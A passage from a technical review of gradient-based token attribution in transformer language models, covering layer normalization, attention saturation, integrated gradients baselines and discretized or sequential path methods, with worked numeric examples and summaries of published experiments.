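where p now also includes BERT's embedding for the segment of the text. The word's gradient × input score is just the position and segment score with its sign reversed, which makes it hard to interpret as the word's contribution. Llama models represent position by rotating the queries and keys inside attention, after normalization, so position does not break the invariance there.

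In most current models, the largest departure from scale invariance probably comes from the residual stream, the vector to which each layer adds its output. Each layer reads a normalized copy of this vector but adds its output to the unnormalized original. Lengthening an embedding therefore doesn't change what the first layer adds, but it makes that addition smaller relative to the embedding.

Suppose a model's only input is a word with the embedding (3, 4), which normalizes to (0.6, 0.8). The layer multiplies these numbers by 15 and 1.25 and adds the result, (9, 1), to the original embedding. The sum is (12, 5), which has length 13. The target is the first number after a final normalization, 12/13 = 0.92. Without the word, the target would be 0. But the word's gradient × input score is −0.075, because a longer embedding would turn the sum slightly away from the first axis. The score measures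 the effect of strengthening the embedding relative to the layer's addition, which is rarely the effect of interest.

Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, studied these departures in small transformers that recognize three-dimensional shapes from sets of points. When they removed the residual stream, only a bias added before normalization still made the model sensitive to a shape's size. The full model had learned to reduce the residual stream's influence by making the attention outputs longer than the vectors they were added to. A language model that did the same would move closer to the ideal, where gradient × input is zero. But language-model training does not reward ignoring an embedding's length the way their training rewarded ignoring a shape's size.

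### Holding the normalizer fixed

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, traced where gradient × input loses credit by comparing its total just before and just after each operation in a transformer. They call it conservation when the two totals match. For layer normalization without its learned γ and β, they proved that

total before = (1 − Var / (ε + Var)) × total after

where Var is the variance of the numbers. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 10⁻⁶, only a millionth of the credit survives the backward pass.

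Attention also breaks conservation, and it can inflate the total attribution. Edin and colleagues give an example in which the query is 4x and the key is 5x, with x = 3. Their product is 12 × 15 = 180, and setting x to zero removes all of it. But gradient × input attributes 360 to x, because the gradients through the query and the key each contribute the full 180.

Ali and colleagues propose treating the denominator √(var(x) + ε) and the attention weights as constants when computing gradients. This changes only the backward pass, so the model's prediction stays the same. For (3, 4), the denominator is fixed at 5, so the target becomes x₁/5. Its gradient is (0.2, 0), and the vector's score is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, the entire target. In the residual example, fixing both denominators gives the word the full 0.92 instead of −0.075.

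Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) use the same rule for normalization in *AttnLRP*, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers. They show that the rule follows from approximating the layer around zero instead of around the real input, which is a better justification than convenience. Unlike Ali and colleagues, they let credit pass through the attention weights, and they split credit equally between any two quantities the model multiplies.

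Ali and colleagues tested their changes by starting with a text of only "unknown" tokens and restoring the real tokens in order of score, highest first. With a good attribution, the probability of the correct answer should rise quickly. On short film reviews, the average probability as tokens were restored was 0.847 for gradient × input, 0.855 with fixed attention weights, 0.907 with fixed normalization and 0.908 with both. Fixing the normalization improved results on all nine datasets, which included molecules and images of digits as well as text. Fixing the attention weights helped less and made results slightly worse on two datasets.

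With both changes, the totals also came closer to the model's output, although small gaps remained, probably because of biases. On the digit images, the totals from ordinary gradient × input had a strong negative correlation with the outputs.

Neither method solves attention saturation. In the example with y = sigmoid(7x₁) × x₂, fixing the attention weight gives "sentiment" a score of exactly zero, since the word acts only through that weight. AttnLRP assigns half of the credit to the weight, but its rule for the softmax still contains the factor that is nearly zero when the weight is 0.999. As a result, "charming" gets 0.50, "sentiment" gets less than 0.004, and the rest of the credit goes to neither word.

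Researchers also disagree about which treatment of attention is better. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared both treatments with the effects of removing one token at a time from BERT's input. On short film reviews, scores computed with fixed attention weights had an average correlation of 0.52 with these effects, against 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews the two were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Most of the improvement came from fixing the weights in the middle and later layers. The paper suggests that the slope of the softmax misrepresents the effect of removing a token completely, which is also the problem with saturated attention.

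Achtibat and colleagues got the opposite result with Llama 2 7B, where AttnLRP ordered tokens for removal better than fixed attention weights did. The two results come from different models and different tests. Redundant tokens get little importance when tokens are removed one at a time, but when many are removed in sequence, a method scores better if it finds all the redundant ones. The results therefore do not show which method handles saturation better.

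### A gradient of a different function

The main objection to fixing the normalizer is that the result is no longer the gradient of the model. With the denominator fixed at 5, the second number in (3, 4) appears to have no effect on the target, but in the actual model, raising it from 4 to 5 lowers the target from 0.60 to 0.51. Someone who wants to know how the model would respond to a small change needs the real gradient.

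This matters when people use modified gradients in place of real ones. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses scores based on AttnLRP to judge which variables influence a forecast, and treats the average size of these scores as a stand-in for the average squared gradient. In the example above, that average would be zero for the second number even though the target responds to it.

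Modified gradients can also depend on how a programmer writes a function. For positive x₁, the formulas x₁/√(x₁² + x₂²) and 1/√(1 + (x₂/x₁)²) give the same result, but the second doesn't divide by the length of the vector, so it has no such denominator to hold constant. This dependence violates implementation invariance, the requirement that led Sundararajan and colleagues to reject DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation.

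You et al. proved that AttnLRP's rule for multiplication has the same weakness. Take the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the model multiplies 2 by 3 first, equal splitting gives the three numbers scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. They also built two versions of a small digit classifier that had the same weights and computed the same function but multiplied the attention matrices in different orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79, while those from integrated gradients agreed perfectly.

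This weakness is mostly theoretical for normalization, because nearly all transformers compute it the same way. An analyst who compares words within one model will encounter only one version of the formula.

For layer normalization, the choice between the real and the modified gradient depends on the question. When one part of the running vector shrinks, normalization enlarges the rest, which partly makes up for the loss. Edin and colleagues hold the denominator constant to exclude this compensation, which makes important parts look unimportant. But the compensation does happen in the model, so an estimate of what the model would do without that part should include it. The modified gradient is better suited to dividing an existing output among the parts of the model, because with a constant denominator, the normalized vector is a sum of their contributions.

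One experiment suggests that layer normalization is not always the main source of error in gradient-based estimates. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 Small fine-tuned to work without layer normalization. The researchers used gradients to estimate the effect of replacing its internal activations with those from another prompt. The estimates were no more accurate than in a similarly fine-tuned GPT-2 Small that kept layer normalization.

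One explanation is that these estimates compare two real activations, whose difference rarely points in the direction that normalization ignores. If so, the problem mainly affects comparisons with zero, including gradient × input in its usual form. But this can't be the whole explanation, because holding the denominator constant usually improved faithfulness in the tests by Edin and colleagues, even though they used a nonzero baseline, the embedding of a space.

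## How often saturation occurs in language models

Saturation can occur in trained transformers, but how common it is depends on how it is defined. A model can assign a probability near 1 to half its predictions without any input word losing attribution relative to the others.

### Three different counts

The easiest measure of saturation is the share of predictions in which the model is nearly certain of the next token. Another is the number of inputs for which the target has stopped changing by the end of the path from the baseline. For attributing the target to individual words, the most useful measure is the share of tokens whose gradient is tiny even though ablating them changes the target a lot.

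None of these implies another. The table compares three logit differences at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0).

| Logit difference | Probability of the answer | Slope at the input ÷ average slope on the path | Saturated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6x₁ + 4x₂ − 3 | 0.999 | 1 | None |
| min(x₁ + x₂, 1) | 0.73 | 0 | None |
| sigmoid(7x₁) × x₂ | 0.73 | 1.01 | x₁ |

The linear function gives a nearly certain prediction but rises steadily all the way to the input. The capped sum is flat from α = 0.5 onwards, but its inputs are redundant, so neither is saturated by itself. In the product, x₁ has a tiny gradient although removing it halves the output. The curve still rises to the end because x₂ keeps growing, so it doesn't show that the function is flat in x₁.

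The counts also depend on the target. If the target is the probability, the curve is almost always flat when the model is nearly certain, because the slope contains the factor p(1 − p). For the linear function, the slope of the probability at the input is only about 1% of its average slope along the path. Plots of probability will therefore be flat wherever the model is confident, even if nothing inside the network has saturated.

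### Near-certain predictions

Near-certain predictions are common, at least in mathematical reasoning. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They computed the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at over a million tokens in its answers. The entropy was below 0.01 for 50.64% of the tokens and above 0.672 for 20%.

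An entropy below 0.01 means the top token has a probability of at least 0.9987. The slope p(1 − p) is then at most 0.0013, nearly 200 times smaller than at p = 0.5, and in bfloat16 the probability rounds to exactly 1. An entropy of 0.672 corresponds roughly to a 60/40 choice between two tokens.

Saturation may be much less common among the predictions that people want to explain. Wang and colleagues found that the most certain tokens were often word endings, code fragments and pieces of mathematical expressions. An analyst rarely needs to know why a model finished a word it had already started. The least certain tokens included words such as "however", "because" and "suppose", which set the direction of the next step.

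Post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and suit its users, makes predictions more confident. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, compared base models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families with their post-trained versions. Their measure was the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens:

branching factor = exp(average entropy per token)

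Post-training divided the branching factor by 2 to 5 overall, and sometimes cut it from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. The branching factor also tended to fall as the answer grew longer, so an answer that follows a long chain of reasoning is likely to be a more confident prediction than one given immediately.

These figures do not show what share of predictions are near-certain, because Yang and colleagues computed entropy from only the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability. A top token with a probability of 0.9 therefore counts as the only option, just like one with a probability of 0.9999, although p(1 − p) is 900 times smaller for the second.

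Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers seems to change the pattern less. Wang and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-14B this way and looked at which positions in its answers were among the 20% most uncertain. The base and trained models agreed on 86.67% of these positions. Training mainly changed the entropy of tokens that were already uncertain, while nearly certain tokens stayed nearly certain.

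Analysts should therefore expect the gradient of a probability to be tiny much of the time, but its small size is not evidence that gradients rank the words wrongly.

### Flat paths in two older text models

Sundararajan and colleagues reported the first evidence of flat paths in a language model in their 2016 paper, which also covered image classifiers. They trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text. They gave the model the first 10 words of each of 20 randomly chosen test passages. Then they multiplied all ten embeddings by α and plotted the probability of the next word as α rose from 0 to 1.

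All the curves but one started near zero, moved around in the middle and flattened near α = 1. In the exception, the next word was the placeholder for words outside the model's vocabulary, and the probability was already above zero at α = 0.

One of their examples is a sentence that begins "the shareholders claimed more than". The model gave "than" a probability of 0.5307 after reading the first four words, which scored as follows:

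| | the | shareholders | claimed | more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.1814 | −0.1363 | 0.1890 | 0.6609 |
| Gradient | 0.0007 | −0.0021 | 0.0054 | −0.0009 |

Integrated gradients gives most of the credit to "more", which is the obvious reason to expect "than". The plain gradient gives "more" a slightly negative score and ranks "claimed" highest.

The flatness behind these tiny gradients must have arisen before the output softmax, because the prediction was not confident. At p = 0.5307, the softmax factor p(1 − p) is 0.249, almost its maximum of 0.25. Dividing the scores by this factor gives the scores for the log-odds, and "more" still gets only −0.0036. The logits of image classifiers also flatten, as Sundararajan and colleagues and Miglani and colleagues both found, and the probability can level off well below 1.

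The example does not quite prove that "more" was saturated. The word's small score could also come from cancellation within the word, and the comparison does not include an ablation of "more".

In a second example, the model gave the company name "ual" a probability of only 0.0062, although the name had appeared earlier in the sentence. Integrated gradients gave the earlier "ual" the highest score, about twice that of the second-highest word, "after". The plain gradient scored both "after" and "news" above "ual". Here the softmax does shrink the gradients, because p(1 − p) is about 40 times smaller than at p = 0.5. But this factor is the same for every word, so it cannot explain why the plain gradient ranked "ual" lower.

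Twenty curves from one small model are limited evidence about current systems. An LSTM also passes information through sigmoid and tanh functions at every word, and both level off for large inputs. Transformers have fewer such functions, so they could saturate less often. The flat stretch varied in length even among the networks in the 2016 paper. It took up most of the path for most of the photographs, but only about the last tenth in a network that predicts which molecules act on a given protein.

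In *IG²*, Zhuo and Ge (2024) trained a TextCNN, a small convolutional network, to sort questions from the TREC dataset into six classes by the type of answer they call for. They plotted the model's probability for its predicted class along a straight path, averaged over 100 questions. They report that this path has a saturated stretch where the output barely changes, and that a path following the model's gradients leaves this stretch sooner. They used an all-zero embedding as the baseline for integrated gradients on this dataset, but did not say which baseline the plotted path starts from.

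The curve is an average, so it cannot show how many of the questions had flat paths. It also plots the probability rather than the logit, so the flat stretch could come entirely from confident predictions.

### Flat regions inside transformers

Nobody appears to have published a count of flat baseline-to-input paths for a current transformer. Recent warnings about saturation often rely on small formulas, which show how saturation works but don't measure how often it happens. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses toy ReLU and GELU functions to show that integrated gradients also fails if the whole path lies in a flat region. Sarpong and Commey use an exponential curve that levels off.

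The closest measurements follow paths between two real prompts. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the model's internal vectors, A and B, at the last position of each prompt, just after the first layer. They ran the rest of the model on 50 mixtures, A + α(B − A), and measured how far the final vector moved from its value for A.

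For three similar pairs of prompts, the output of Qwen2-0.5B barely moved at first, then jumped, then barely moved again. One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" as the last word. The logit difference between the two prompts' top predictions followed a similar curve. But when the last words were close substitutes, such as "mist" and "dust", the output moved at a nearly constant rate.

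Janiak and colleagues then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books on OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The median curve jumped more sharply in larger models and later in training, whereas untrained models had nearly straight curves. They saw similar results in the GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama families, but not in Gemma.

This is good evidence that trained transformers often respond little to small changes around a real internal vector but strongly to large ones. Cancellation cannot explain the flat start, because the distance measures movement of the final vector in any direction. The difference between the pairs also suggests that a baseline word close in meaning to the original is less likely to cause problems than a distant one, although this difference was weaker in larger Qwen2 models. However, the experiment changes only the last position,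 and a median curve does not show what share of the paths are flat.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, measured gradients inside GPT-2 using a sentence in which Laura gives a snack to Amy. They moved one internal activation between its value for this sentence and its value for a version with a different name in place of the second "Laura". The gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. The output softmax did not cause this, because the target was the logit difference between the two names. But the result covers only one of the 32,491 connections in GPT-2 Small, and the path had only five steps, so each flat stretch is based on at most two points.

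In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied larger models: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They rotated internal vectors and measured how fast the output of the next few layers changed with the angle. The output changed slowly near vectors from real text and fastest at about 90 degrees from them. A band of fast change also separated pairs of real vectors, but generally not pairs of artificial vectors with similar statistics.

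These results support the idea of flat regions with steep boundaries, but they do not apply to integrated gradients with a zero baseline, because a straight path from zero changes only an embedding's length, which rotation keeps fixed. Finlayson and colleagues chose circles partly because straight lines led to vectors of extreme length, which were hard to interpret. Their results are more relevant to paths from one word to another.

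There is also slight evidence that activations inside transformers may not level off as they do in image classifiers. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that different ways of extending integrated gradients to the inside of a language model agree closely. It suggests that they agree because internal activations change by similar amounts at each step as the input moves along the path. In the image classifier from 2016, by contrast, the intermediate layers levelled off. Saturation could still occur in a transformer, because an activation can change steadily while its effect on the target levels off.

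### Counting saturated tokens

There is even less evidence about individual tokens. Kramár and colleagues found queries and keys in Pythia-12B that the plain gradient ranked far too low, and Edin and colleagues found attention self-repair in every input they tested, but neither result measures how many tokens are saturated.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) comes closer to the right comparison by plotting each token's integrated gradients score against the effect of ablating that token, for ten responses from Gemma-4-E4B-it and ten from DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The correlation was lower when the plots included every token, probably because most tokens had low scores, which are more affected by noise. The same plot with plain gradients would reveal candidates for saturation, which are tokens with a low score but a large ablation effect. It would also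 need to exclude the many tokens that hardly matter, since they would obscure the result.

A full measurement could start with 1,000 prompts from several kinds of text and use the log-odds of the model's prediction as the target, so that the output softmax cannot cause flatness. Let h(α) be the target along the path. A simple measure of flatness near the input is

r = (highest h − lowest h for α from 0.9 to 1) / |h(1) − h(0)|

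A straight line gives r = 0.1, and a path that is flat at the end gives a value near 0. Prompts where h(1) and h(0) are almost equal would have to be left out.

For each token that matters under ablation, the researcher would then compare the ablation effect with two estimates from the gradient:

- ‖gᵢ‖ × ‖eᵢ − bᵢ‖, as in the definition of saturation.
- |gᵢ · (eᵢ − bᵢ)|, the change that the slope predicts in the direction of the baseline.

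Both estimates are necessary because embeddings have so many dimensions. In a model with 4,096 numbers per embedding, a gradient that points in a random direction typically has only about 1/64 of its length along the line to the baseline. So the second estimate can be tiny while the first is large, in which case the token is not saturated. If both estimates are small at the input and at the points 5% and 10% of the way to the baseline, the token is very likely saturated.

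With a zero baseline, normalization can make the path look flat even if there is no saturation. Repeating the test with other real words as the baseline would show how much of the flatness comes from the zero baseline.

Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many feed-forward networks, also complicate the measurement because the selected networks can change along the path. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) applied integrated gradients with a zero baseline to one such model, OLMoE-1B-7B, on 120 questions. The sum of the scores was far from the total that completeness requires when the model reselected its networks at each step, and much closer when the selection was held fixed. A change of networks can make the target jump, and the gradients don't capture that jump. The gradients could therefore be small along the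 whole path even when the target changes a lot, so the measurement should record h(α) as well as the gradients.

For prompts of 100 tokens, all this would take about 400 runs of the model per prompt and baseline, which is practical for a model with 8 billion parameters. The results could also test whether, as Sundararajan and colleagues suspected in 2016, gradients saturate only after a network has learned its features well, once the input lies far from the boundary between one answer and another. The sharper jumps that Janiak and colleagues saw later in training fit this idea. If it is right, saturated tokens should be more common in confident predictions than in uncertain ones, even with the log-odds as the target.

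## What integrated gradients adds up when the input is text

Integrated gradients is meant to recover credit that saturation hides, by collecting gradients from points where the target is still changing. But it weights every point on the path equally, including points where the target is flat and points that resemble no real text. The scores therefore depend heavily on the baseline, which is where the path starts.

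### What stands for a missing word

Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the model's output at the baseline is close to zero, because the attributions then add up to the output for the input. They warn that this check isn't enough. For example, someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope so that a classifier gives "elephant" a score of zero, then use it as the baseline for a picture of an elephant. The attributions could then include artifacts of the altered picture.

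The all-zero embedding, the baseline originally proposed for text, is a vector that the model never encountered in training. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no clear pattern in the integrated gradients scores for a question-answering model, and speculated that the zero baseline was to blame. The cancellation that normalization causes with a zero baseline is another reason for doubt.

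Using padding as the baseline gives the model a token it has normally learned to ignore, although padding seems a more natural choice. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues that an untrained padding embedding could lie close to some words and far from others. He prefers the mask token, which BERT and similar models were trained to treat as a gap to fill.

Measurements of the output at the baseline also favour the mask. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compared all-mask texts with all-padding texts. At 100 tokens, the model's output was 0.07 for masks and 1.12 for padding, although at a single token the outputs were almost equal, at 1.36 and 1.40. An output near zero makes the scores easier to read, but it does not prove that the model treats a row of masks as an absence of information.

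Enguehard's experiments are better evidence. He tested three BERT-family models on three datasets of film reviews, which the models classify as positive or negative. One of his measures is comprehensiveness, the drop in the probability of the predicted class after deleting the 20% of words with the highest scores. Switching the baseline from padding to mask raised the comprehensiveness of integrated gradients in all nine combinations of model and dataset, for example from 0.25 to 0.45 for DistilBERT on the SST-2 reviews.

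His log-odds measure, which replaces words instead of deleting them, is less useful for comparing baselines. Gradient × input has no baseline, yet its log-odds results also differ between the padding and mask experiments. This suggests that the replacement token used in the test changed too.

Most current language models have no mask token, because they are trained only to predict the next token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* avoids this problem by using a model trained with masking, and argues that the path from the mask to a word follows a well-defined direction. Training covers both ends of that path but not the mixtures in between, such as an even mix of the mask and "charming".

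For ordinary next-token models, Wang and Atanasova's *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses the end-of-text marker, which they regard as neutral. Liu and colleagues avoid such markers when they replace tokens in their tests, because the markers can attract much attention. Edin and colleagues use the embedding of a space. A space is at least a real token, though a long row of spaces is unusual outside formatted text and code.

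The analyst must also decide which positions to replace. In the prompt "The sentiment of the review 'dull but charming' is", if every token is replaced, the attributions explain why the model produces "positive" at all. If only the three words of the review are replaced, they explain why this review leads to "positive", given the question. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) takes the second approach with models that read both text and images. It replaces the user's text with padding and the image with a black one, leaving the prompt template and special tokens unchanged. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) likewise keeps the special tokens of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, so their scores are exactly zero. It fills the remaining positions with zeros, masks, padding or the average embedding.

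The baseline can also be another complete prompt. Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *XU-RS*, attributed a model's uncertainty about an invented medical question to the question's tokens, eight of which gave a decisive test result. With 128 other questions as baselines, those eight tokens received 2% of the total attribution. When the baseline was the same question without the test result, they received 53%. Most of the other tokens were identical in that baseline and the original question, so their scores had to be zero. Neither figure is the test result's true share, since each comes from a different comparison.

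### Gradients from the flat part of the path

Miglani and colleagues found that, in image classifiers, the flat part of a path can contribute substantially to the scores even though the target barely changes there. In the Inception-v3 network, the logit reached 90% of its rise by an average α of 0.28, but the vector of scores collected after that point was about 2.5 times as long as the one collected before it.

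This is possible because the slope of the target along the path is a sum in which large positive and negative terms can cancel. In Zhuo and Ge's geometric description, the gradient and the path point in dissimilar directions in a flat region.

The next table shows an invented case with two words, where the target rises by 1 in total.

| Part of the path | "charming" | "but" | Sum | Length of the vector |
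|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 30% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Last 70% | −0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.92 |
| Whole path | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.82 |

"Charming" accounts for most of the rise, but including the flat stretch reverses the ranking. Completeness holds for each part of the path and for the whole, so adding up the scores would not reveal the reversal.

The effect also appeared in the two other networks that Miglani and colleagues tested, where the scores from after the 90% point were about 1.7 to 1.8 times as large as those from before it. In two of the three networks, even the scores from after the 99% point were larger than those from before it. The gradient was largest where the logit rose, but it stayed well above zero afterwards, and the flat part of the path was usually longer than the steep part. The complete scores for Inception-v3 therefore resembled those from the flat part (a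 cosine of 0.88) more than those from the steep part (0.63).

Contributions from a flat stretch can be correct even when they offset each other. Miglani and colleagues tested whether the late contributions in the image classifiers were informative by removing the highest-scoring pixels first, then starting again and removing the lowest-scoring pixels first. The more the two results differ, the better the scores separate important pixels from unimportant ones. For Inception-v3, the difference was 0.28 for scores from the steep part, 0.16 for scores from the flat part and 0.25 for the whole path. The three ranked in the same order in the other two networks. Scores from the steep part also changed less when the researchers added slight noise to the image.

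Their remedy, Split IG, finds the first α at which the target has completed a chosen share of its total change, such as 90%, and leaves out the rest of the path. The scores then sum to that share of the difference in the target between input and baseline.

All this evidence comes from photographs. Miglani and colleagues suggested testing the idea beyond image classification, but there seems to be no published replication on text. The effect could be weaker on text because a token's score is usually a sum of thousands of products, so erratic contributions from the flat stretch would partly cancel within each token.

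Split IG also assumes that the target rises and then levels off. In the small LSTM that Sundararajan and colleagues studied in 2016, the probability often rose and fell midway along the path. If the target briefly overshoots, it would pass the 90% mark too early, and Split IG would discard part of the path where the target was still changing. Miglani and colleagues advise plotting the target and the length of the gradient along the path, which would reveal an overshoot.

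### Large gradients near the baseline

Discarding the end of the path gives more weight to its beginning, and in language models the beginning may be the worse part. Liu and colleagues examined this with Llama 3.2 1B and a sentence in which "Columbia" seems to lead the model to predict that a person is "liberal". The plain gradient was longest at "Columbia", but integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave very high scores to the first tokens.

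They then plotted the length of each token's gradient at several points on the path. Near α = 0.01, the gradients were large and concentrated on the earliest tokens, falling roughly exponentially with position. At intermediate values of α, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. The pattern approached that of the plain gradient only towards α = 1.

Liu and colleagues attribute the concentration on early tokens to attention sinks. An attention sink is a position, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of many heads' attention regardless of what the token there means. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head has to place its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant, and the first token is visible from every later position. When all the embeddings are close to zero, they carry little content that could draw attention away from the sink.

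This account explains where the gradients concentrate, but not why they are so large. A likely reason, which Liu and colleagues do not test, is that normalization makes gradients grow as 1/α near a zero baseline until ε stops the growth. With ε at 10⁻⁵ and embeddings whose entries have a mean square of 1, the gradient through the first normalization would be about 95 times as large at α = 0.01 as at the real input. With a mean square of 0.0001, it would be only about 3 times as large. The start of the path should therefore dominate more in some models than in others.

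The scores go wrong when the gradients near the baseline are both large and different in pattern from those elsewhere on the path. Large gradients alone would not change the ranking of the tokens. If a model's output did not depend on the length of its embeddings, the gradient would change only in size along the path. In a real transformer, the pattern can change too, because shrinking the embeddings also changes their size relative to what the layers add.

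The diagnosis is based on one sentence, and nobody removed "Columbia" to confirm that the prediction depended on it. Liu and colleagues also scored each token by the length of its vector of products instead of the usual signed sum. Near a zero baseline, normalization makes the products within each token largely cancel when summed, so signed scores would probably contain less of the distortion.

They suggest that the distortion contributed to the weak results of integrated gradients in their ablation tests. But those tests used 20 points starting at α = 0.05, so gradients at α = 0.01 did not directly affect the results. To have contributed, the distortion would have to extend to at least α = 0.05.

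Their conclusion that integrated gradients performs poorly for large language models is broader than this evidence supports. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer a model's output, found integrated gradients more reliable than the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. Still, the diagnosis is a good reason to inspect the start of the path before trusting scores from a zero baseline.

### How many steps are enough

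Sundararajan and colleagues reported in 2017 that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough. Larger language models seem to need more. Wang and Atanasova tried nine settings from 100 to 1,500 steps on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each setting, they measured the completeness gap, which is the difference between the sum of the scores and the actual change in the target. The gap shrank little beyond about 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral. Qwen converged more slowly, so they used 1,000 steps for it.

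Achara and colleagues explained the uncertainty of a model based on SmolLM3-3B, which has 3 billion parameters. When they used 128 other questions as baselines, they took 512 steps for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five, so a single explanation required 73,216 gradient evaluations. The studies used different targets and tolerances, so their step counts are not strictly comparable, but they show that the old rule of thumb is unsafe.

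More steps also weaken the compute argument for integrated gradients. With 500 steps, the method needs 500 forward and 500 backward passes. Removing each token of a 500-token prompt in turn needs 501 forward passes, so ablation takes less compute for prompts of that length or shorter.

Using too few steps doesn't necessarily spoil the token ranking. Enguehard found that going from 50 to 250 steps on BERT cut the average gap from 0.304 to 0.055 but raised comprehensiveness only from 0.345 to 0.352. Achara and colleagues sampled points on the path at random in four test cases and compared runs with different numbers of samples. With other questions as baselines, the token rankings had a median correlation of 0.995, although the median gap was 0.065, above their tolerance of 0.01. With a zero baseline, the rankings still correlated at 0.984, but the gap was 0.64, which is large for an uncertainty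 measure that runs from 0 to 1. A target that changes steeply near the zero baseline would produce such a gap, because random samples rarely land in the steep part.

Adding steps can worsen the distortion near a zero baseline, because some of the extra points lie closer to zero. If the gradient's length is proportional to 1/α along the whole path, the first tenth of the path supplies 42% of the summed lengths with 20 steps and 69% with 1,000.

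A small completeness gap shows that the program has added up the gradients accurately. It doesn't show that the path was sensible, because the total is the same for every path between the same two endpoints, including paths through meaningless mixtures of words.

A small gap also does not rule out a faulty baseline, as one of Achara and colleagues' cases shows. Adding a decisive test result to a medical question lowered the model's uncertainty by 0.479. To explain this drop, they used the question without the result as the baseline, but first had to fit it to the length and token positions of the longer prompt. The fitting changed the model's response so much that the difference became a rise of 0.003. The scores summed to 0.003 with a gap of about 0.00001, but they explained this rise instead of the original drop.

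The gap is also zero in the ReLU example from *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*. The output there is constant along the whole path, so every score is zero. A baseline on the other side of the ReLU's threshold would have produced nonzero scores.

Cui and Fan nevertheless propose judging attributions by this kind of error, and think that tests based on removing features are crude and sometimes wrong. They are right that the error is precise and needs no assumptions about which features ought to matter. But all the cases above would count as good by this measure, so it can only supplement a test that changes the input.

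### Paths that pass close to real words

Sanyal and Ren tried to keep the path closer to the real words that the model met in training. Their method, Discretized Integrated Gradients, builds a path of m points that bends towards real words:

1. Start at the word's embedding and look up its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary.
2. Pick one neighbour as the anchor.
3. Check that each number in the anchor lies between the word's number and the baseline's. Replace any that does not with a value 1/m of the way from the word's number to the baseline's.
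4. Use the corrected anchor as the next point on the path, then repeat the search from the original anchor.

Suppose the word is (1, 0.4), the baseline is (0, 0), m is 30 and the anchor is (0.7, 0.6). The anchor's first number already lies between 0 and 1, so it stays the same. Its second number is above 0.4, so it becomes 0.4 − 0.4/30 = 0.387, and the next point is (0.7, 0.387). One version of the method picks the anchor that needs the smallest correction, and the other picks the anchor with the most numbers already in range. The score is the sum of the gradient at each point times the distance to the next point.

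Sanyal and Ren reported that, with padding as the baseline, their method outperformed integrated gradients and three other gradient methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. For DistilBERT on SST-2, the first version reduced the average distance between the path and the nearest word from 0.344 to 0.229 and raised comprehensiveness from 0.248 to 0.310. In a separate study, people ranked its explanations above those of integrated gradients.

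The careful choice of anchors accounts for only part of the gain, most of which seems to come from pulling the path towards words of any kind. Picking anchors at random from the whole vocabulary achieved about 90% of the improvement in log-odds over integrated gradients on the IMDB reviews, and about 65% on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews.

The discretized path loses its advantage with a better baseline. Enguehard compared the two methods on three measures in each of nine settings. The discretized path did better in 25 of the 27 comparisons when the baseline was padding, but the straight path did better in 26 when it was the mask token. He took this as evidence against the idea that staying close to real words is important. The results may show only that bending the path mainly compensated for a poor baseline.

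The discretized path is meant to avoid unfamiliar inputs and doesn't specifically address flat stretches. It also makes numerical error harder to control, because adding points lengthens the path and increases the completeness gap. Sanyal and Ren instead insert midpoints between existing points. Three rounds reduced the gap from 4.9% to 1.9% but slightly worsened the log-odds result, from −1.259 to −1.181 (lower is better).

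### Moving one word at a time

Enguehard's own method, Sequential Integrated Gradients, keeps the path straight but moves only one word at a time. To score "charming", it starts from "dull but [MASK]" and moves the third embedding from the mask to "charming", while "dull" and "but" keep their real values. It repeats this for each of the other words, then rescales the scores within the sentence. Because each path mixes only one word with the baseline, the rest of the sentence keeps its meaning.

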